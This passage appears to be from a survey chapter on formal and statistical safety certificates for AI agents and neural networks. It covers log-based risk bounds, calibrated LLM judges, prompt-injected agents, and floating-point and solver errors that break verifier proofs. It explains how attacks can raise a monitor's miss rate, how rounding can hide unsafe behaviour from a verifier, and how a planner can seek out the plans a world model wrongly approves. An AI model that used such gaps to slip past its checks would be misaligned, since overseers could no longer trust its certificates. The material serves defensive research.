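While the SDP bounds the risk of one recorded trace, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) bounds the risk over a whole task, before it starts and for every model that might run it. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts about the environment, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation. The engineer then uses logs to measure how often each type of call led from one combination of facts to another.

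Because logs are finite, the method allows for error in these frequencies. Suppose there are R combinations of facts and calls with uncertain outcomes, and one call has two possible outcomes, harmless and harmful. With n records of that call, its chance of harm can exceed the observed share by up to

√(ln(2R/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted chance that any of the R estimates falls outside its range. With R = 20, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records without harm, the chance of harm could still be 5.8% per call, or 45% over ten calls. With 100,000 records, these figures fall to 0.58% and 5.6%.

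The method then calculates the bound backwards from the end of the task, assuming at each step the most dangerous permitted call and the worst probabilities within the ranges. If the bound is too high, the method forbids calls one at a time until the bound meets the limit. The agent can always stop and hand over to a person, so some filter always meets the limit, although that filter may forbid everything else.

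In a grid world with known probabilities, Baheri and Wei certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the exact worst case was 0.9%. They repeated the test on 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certificate.

Another experiment used a simulated file system in which certain sequences of calls cause harm but never appear in the logs. A method that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk, yet an adversarial controller caused harm every time. The robust filter blocked those sequences because it treats a call with too few records as if any listed outcome could happen.

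The same filter then controlled a scripted agent and six versions of small open language models, some of which faced hidden malicious instructions. None caused harm in 1,050 episodes. Without the filter, the worst of them caused harm in 84.7% of episodes. One model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the filter, because after a blocked call it requested the confirmation it had skipped. A smaller model never completed the task with or without the filter.

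The certificate assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next, and that the engineer has listed every possible outcome of each call. The logs can reveal some mistakes. When the researchers removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected the problem in four of the seven cases it could check. But passing the test doesn't prove the chosen facts are sufficient.

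### Calibrating a fallible judge

Some rules, such as "never send personal data", depend on a judgement about meaning, often made by another language model. Conformal calibration uses known violations to set the judge's threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of new ones on average. This guarantee requires the new violations to come from the same population as the known ones. To keep the risk over H steps below δ, Ray allows a miss rate of δ/H per step, which is 0.5% for ten steps and a total risk of 5%.

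With n known violations, this kind of calibration can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), so certifying 0.5% takes at least 199 violations. Ray calibrated 23 judges on half of a set of 35 violations, which is too few to certify even 5%, so every judge had to block everything at that target. With a target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

The average can also understate the errors that matter most. If a call has ten fields and only the recipient is ever wrong, with an error in 5% of calls, the average error per field is 0.5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore calibrates each type of field separately. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) applies calibration to the agent itself, using data from an older policy known to be safe to decide how far a new policy may depart from it.

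Attacks weaken these guarantees as well. If an attacker can raise the judge's miss rate by up to η per step, Ray's bound on the total risk over H steps becomes δ + Hη. With δ = 5%, H = 10 and η = 2%, the bound rises to 25%. Someone who can prove an upper bound on η can compensate with a stricter threshold, but experiments with particular attacks give only a lower bound on η.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next, so a judge's error rates on a fixed set of calls don't determine the risk in deployment. In Ray's test of 949 episodes, one gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it stopped 78% of calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was on.

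## What can make a certificate wrong or too narrow

An attacker can invalidate an agent monitor by changing the failure rates it relies on. A certificate for a trained network can also fail, either because rounding or a bug makes its bound false, or because the bound is true but doesn't cover the situation in which the planner does harm.

### Rounding in the deployed planner

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. Computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Suppose a robot enters a corridor if its score is above 0, and the score is

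0.5 − ((16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216).

In exact arithmetic the score is −0.5 and the robot waits. In single precision the outer bracket is 0, so the score is 0.5 and the robot enters. A computer that subtracts before adding the 1 gets −0.5 again. The same weights can therefore produce different actions on different machines, and a dishonest supplier could use this to hide unsafe behaviour from a verifier.

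Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked image classifiers that had been certified as robust with MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on a MILP solver. They first darkened an image until it only just passed MIPVerify's robustness check. They then used MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brought the classifier closest to a mistake, and added random changes of about 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding in the real software changed the classifier's answer.

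They tried this on 64 images with each of five standard ways of computing the network and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method of computing convolutions, which also rounds the most, accounted for 32 of the 82, and the other four methods accounted for 8 to 18 each.

A loose relaxation gives some protection. The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for images so close to the limit. However, when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, they also found inputs that broke CROWN's guarantee.

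Ordinary rounding does not threaten the certificate for the corridor planner with constants of −0.03. The planner's scores are at most about 15 in size, so single precision changes them by roughly a millionth, far less than the margin of 0.03. For a large network, the margin has to exceed a proven limit on the rounding error of the software that will run it. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger input region instead, because a network can amplify its own rounding errors.

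Another remedy is to restrict the values that weights and outputs can take. If every weight is a multiple of 0.1 and every unit's output is a multiple of 0.01, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 0.001. As long as the rounding error in each computed sum stays below 0.0005, the software can recover the exact value by rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.001. Networks with binary weights and units are an extreme case.

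### Solver tolerances

The verifier's calculations also contain errors. A MILP solver typically accepts a solution that breaks a constraint by less than 0.000001, and treats 0.00001 as the whole number 0. If a hidden unit's output y must satisfy y ≤ 10,000r, where r = 0 means "off", then r = 0.00001 allows an "off" unit to output 0.1. This usually causes a false alarm, which can be detected by running the planner.

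Errors in the upper bound are more dangerous. An LP solver proves a bound by adding up constraints so that the variables cancel, but they may cancel only approximately. Suppose the solver reports that a score is at most −0.5, but the sum leaves a term of 0.000001x, where x is a demand of up to 1,000,000 watts. That term can be as large as 1, so the solver has proved only that the score is at most 0.5.

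Adding the largest possible value of each leftover term to the bound, and rounding up throughout, corrects the error. If demand were measured in megawatts, x would be at most 1 and the same leftover term would be negligible. Jia and Rinard point to MILP methods that give safe bounds of this kind, but in 2020 nobody had applied them to neural networks.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* describes networks built to exploit these errors and make an exact verifier report the wrong robustness. Verifiers based on bound propagation can avoid this particular attack because they don't depend on a MILP solver.

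### Correcting an approximate SDP solution

An SDP solver also returns a dual solution that is only approximately valid. Take two robots on a loop, with directions s₁ and s₂ equal to +1 or −1. The violation is v = (1 − s₁s₂)/2, so V* = 1 if the robots can take any directions. Because s₁² = s₂² = 1, every number λ satisfies

v = 0.5 + 2λ − (λs₁² + λs₂² + ½s₁s₂).

The bracket comes from a matrix with λ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere, whose eigenvalues are λ + ¼ and λ − ¼. If neither eigenvalue is negative, the bracket is at least 0 and v is at most 0.5 + 2λ. The smallest valid λ is 0.25, which gives the correct bound of 1.

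Suppose the solver stops at λ = 0.249 and reports a bound of 0.998. Violations are whole numbers, so this rounds down to 0 and seems to prove that the robots always agree. But the smallest eigenvalue is −0.001. The bracket can therefore be as low as −0.001 × (s₁² + s₂²) = −0.002, and the corrected bound is

0.998 + 0.002 = 1.

This is the same as adding 0.001 to both diagonal entries, which raises the smallest eigenvalue to 0. In general, if the smallest eigenvalue is −δ and the vector of variables has squared length at most R, adding δR to the reported bound makes it valid. The computed eigenvalue is approximate too, so a careful checker uses a slightly larger δ and confirms, using exact fractions, that the shifted matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

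For 3,672 decisions of +1 or −1 and a constant 1, R is 3,673, so an error of δ = 0.000001 adds less than 0.004 to the bound. Hidden units can make the correction much larger. With 100 units that can each reach 1,000, R is 100 million and the same δ adds 100, which would make most bounds useless. Rescaling the units and tightening their limits before solving avoids this.

### Bugs and proof checkers

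A verifier with a sound method can still have bugs in its code. In the 2023 competition, the Marabou team reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of image transformers. These claims later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No competing tool found a counterexample to any of the problems, so the usual comparison between tools could not expose the mistake.

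In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built problems with known answers to test verifiers. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting the usual searches for counterexamples. This gave them 206 problems with hidden violations, and any verifier that declares one of these problems safe must have a bug. They found bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

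The 2026 competition also changed its rules on rounding. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. Under the new rules, described by Ladner and colleagues, the input must satisfy its limits exactly. If the output misses the violation condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that reported the property as proved.

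These measures test the verifier, but a user needs to know whether a particular proof is correct. A much simpler program can check this using a proof tree like the one Marabou writes for Example A. For each final case, the tree stores the multipliers that lead to the contradiction, such as the 2 that turns x₁ ≤ 1 into 2x₁ ≤ 2. The checker repeats this arithmetic and confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

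The checker must be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions, which removes the need to trust the solver. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have built the first formally verified checker for neural network proofs. It adds that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees still produce no proofs to check.

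Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, say that only a few verifiers produce proofs, each in its own format. Their tool combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent checker can read. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of their tests. Proof size remains a problem because the proof records every split the verifier makes. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

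Independent checking matters more as AI systems start to write verifiers. Claude Code, an AI coding agent directed by two researchers over two months, wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second of 13 tools in the 2026 competition. The competition still asks for evidence only when a tool claims a violation. Even a checked proof usually applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed planner has to be analyzed separately.

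### Proofs about the wrong problem

A correct proof guarantees nothing about inputs outside the region it covers. *When to Trust AI* shows a dashboard photograph in which changing one pixel to green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. It also mentions cars misreading road signs, including one on which someone had altered the digit 3. A certificate that allows every pixel to change by a tiny amount covers neither case, because both involve a large change to a small part of the image.

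The rule may be wrong. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the set of unsafe outputs, and a violation as any input that leads to Y. But in their example of a robot facing an obstacle, Y contains the outputs where a turning score exceeds the forward score, which are the safe ones. Their explanation makes the intention clear, but a verifier would check the formula as written. It would report a violation if the robot ever turned away, and approve a robot that always drove into the obstacle.

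A correct formula can also use a limit that has little to do with harm. In the competition's power-grid benchmark, the verifier must prove that constraint violations stay below a given tolerance. The designers adjusted that tolerance based on whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample. This makes the benchmark a good test of verifiers, but a grid operator would need to set the tolerance by what the equipment can withstand.

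Proofs about whole plans also depend on a model of the environment. One competition benchmark concerns a network that keeps a small drone stable. To avoid sines and cosines, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a second network trained to approximate them. A proof then applies to this approximation. Extending it to the real drone requires a bound on the approximation error, or a margin large enough to cover it.

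Perception raises a similar difficulty, because no simple formula describes every image a camera might take. One benchmark, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, uses a second network to generate the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. This reduces the problem from thousands of pixels to four inputs. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include those with glare or a dirty lens.

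Sometimes the verified network is not the one in use. Some databases find records with a tree of small networks, in which the first network selects the next. This tree was hard to verify, so another benchmark replaced it with one larger network trained to do the same job, and any proof applies only to that larger network.

### Limits of scale

The table lists some of the largest networks in the 2026 competition, along with its much smaller image transformers.

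| Network | parameters | inputs that vary | property |
|---|---|---|---|
| image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | same label after changes to the image |
| road-image generator with distance estimator | up to 68 million | 5 | estimated distance is close to the requested one |
| database and video-streaming networks | up to 37 million | 1 to 308 | small prediction error, or larger output for larger input |
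| image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | same label after tiny changes to the image |

These are the problems the organisers set, and the ones that tools solved may be smaller. The TinyImageNet classifier from the 2025 competition, with 3.6 million parameters, is one of the larger networks with many recorded proofs.

Language-model planners are far beyond this scale. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large as the bigger of the two image transformers. Those shrunken transformers also classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

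Even a much faster verifier would need a suitable region of inputs to check. Photographs have a natural one because pixels can change slightly, but changing a single word can reverse the meaning of an instruction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, and nobody has a formula that picks out the ones that matter.

A language model's output is also hard to verify. The model generates a tool call one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. An exact encoding of a 50-token call would therefore need 50 linked copies of the network. The verifier would also need a formal rule for harms such as revealing a secret in a paraphrase. Agent monitors avoid the first problem by checking only finished calls.

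### How far proofs can carry AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that proofs could nevertheless become a foundation for AI safety. In its framework, a world model describes the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

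The best argument for this approach is that nobody has to understand the AI. A network too large to analyse can produce a power schedule, and a small program can check it against every rule. The checker works equally well if the network is mistaken or deceptive. When a full proof is infeasible, the framework allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Critics question whether anyone can build the world model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, states that a formal guarantee is only as good as the model behind it. A model of a power grid can be accurate because engineers know the physics, but a model for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company would have to predict how people respond, including people trying to exploit the system.

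A capable planner also makes the model's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose that, of every 1,000 plans, the model wrongly approves one harmful one. A plan picked at random is unlikely to be one of these, but a planner that examines 10,000 plans will almost certainly find at least one. If ignoring the harm makes that plan look cheaper or faster, the planner will choose it and the proof will wrongly approve it.

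Defenders can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, because it can include every outcome that the designers can't rule out. Uncertainty then raises the bound on harm. Baheri and Wei's log-based filter treats rarely recorded tool calls this way. But a very cautious model may rule out almost every useful action, and it still can't include an outcome that nobody thought of.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that for any fixed, sound proof system, some cases contain too much information to certify, however much computing time is available. This limit doesn't affect ReLU planners with bounded inputs, because exact search eventually settles every such case. It also matters less than it seems for the broader debate, because a developer needs only one useful system that comes with a proof, not a way to certify every safe AI.

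Since 2024, some proposals have focused on the software around the AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists AI-written code, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and containment measures as targets for formal verification. It also states that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends verifying the security of the infrastructure for training and running AI. Few engineers could afford such proofs in the past, but the paper predicts that AI coding agents will make them much cheaper. Vibecheck's result gives some support to this prediction, although writing a good verifier is a different task from proving that a large system is secure.

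The critics have the better case on the behaviour of today's frontier models, because there is no adequate world model and no verifier that can handle the network. The case for proofs is stronger for software, whose behaviour follows from its code and a few assumptions about the hardware. For example, engineers could prove that an agent can reach the internet only through one gateway, but they could not prove in the same way that a message sent through it won't persuade someone to do harm.
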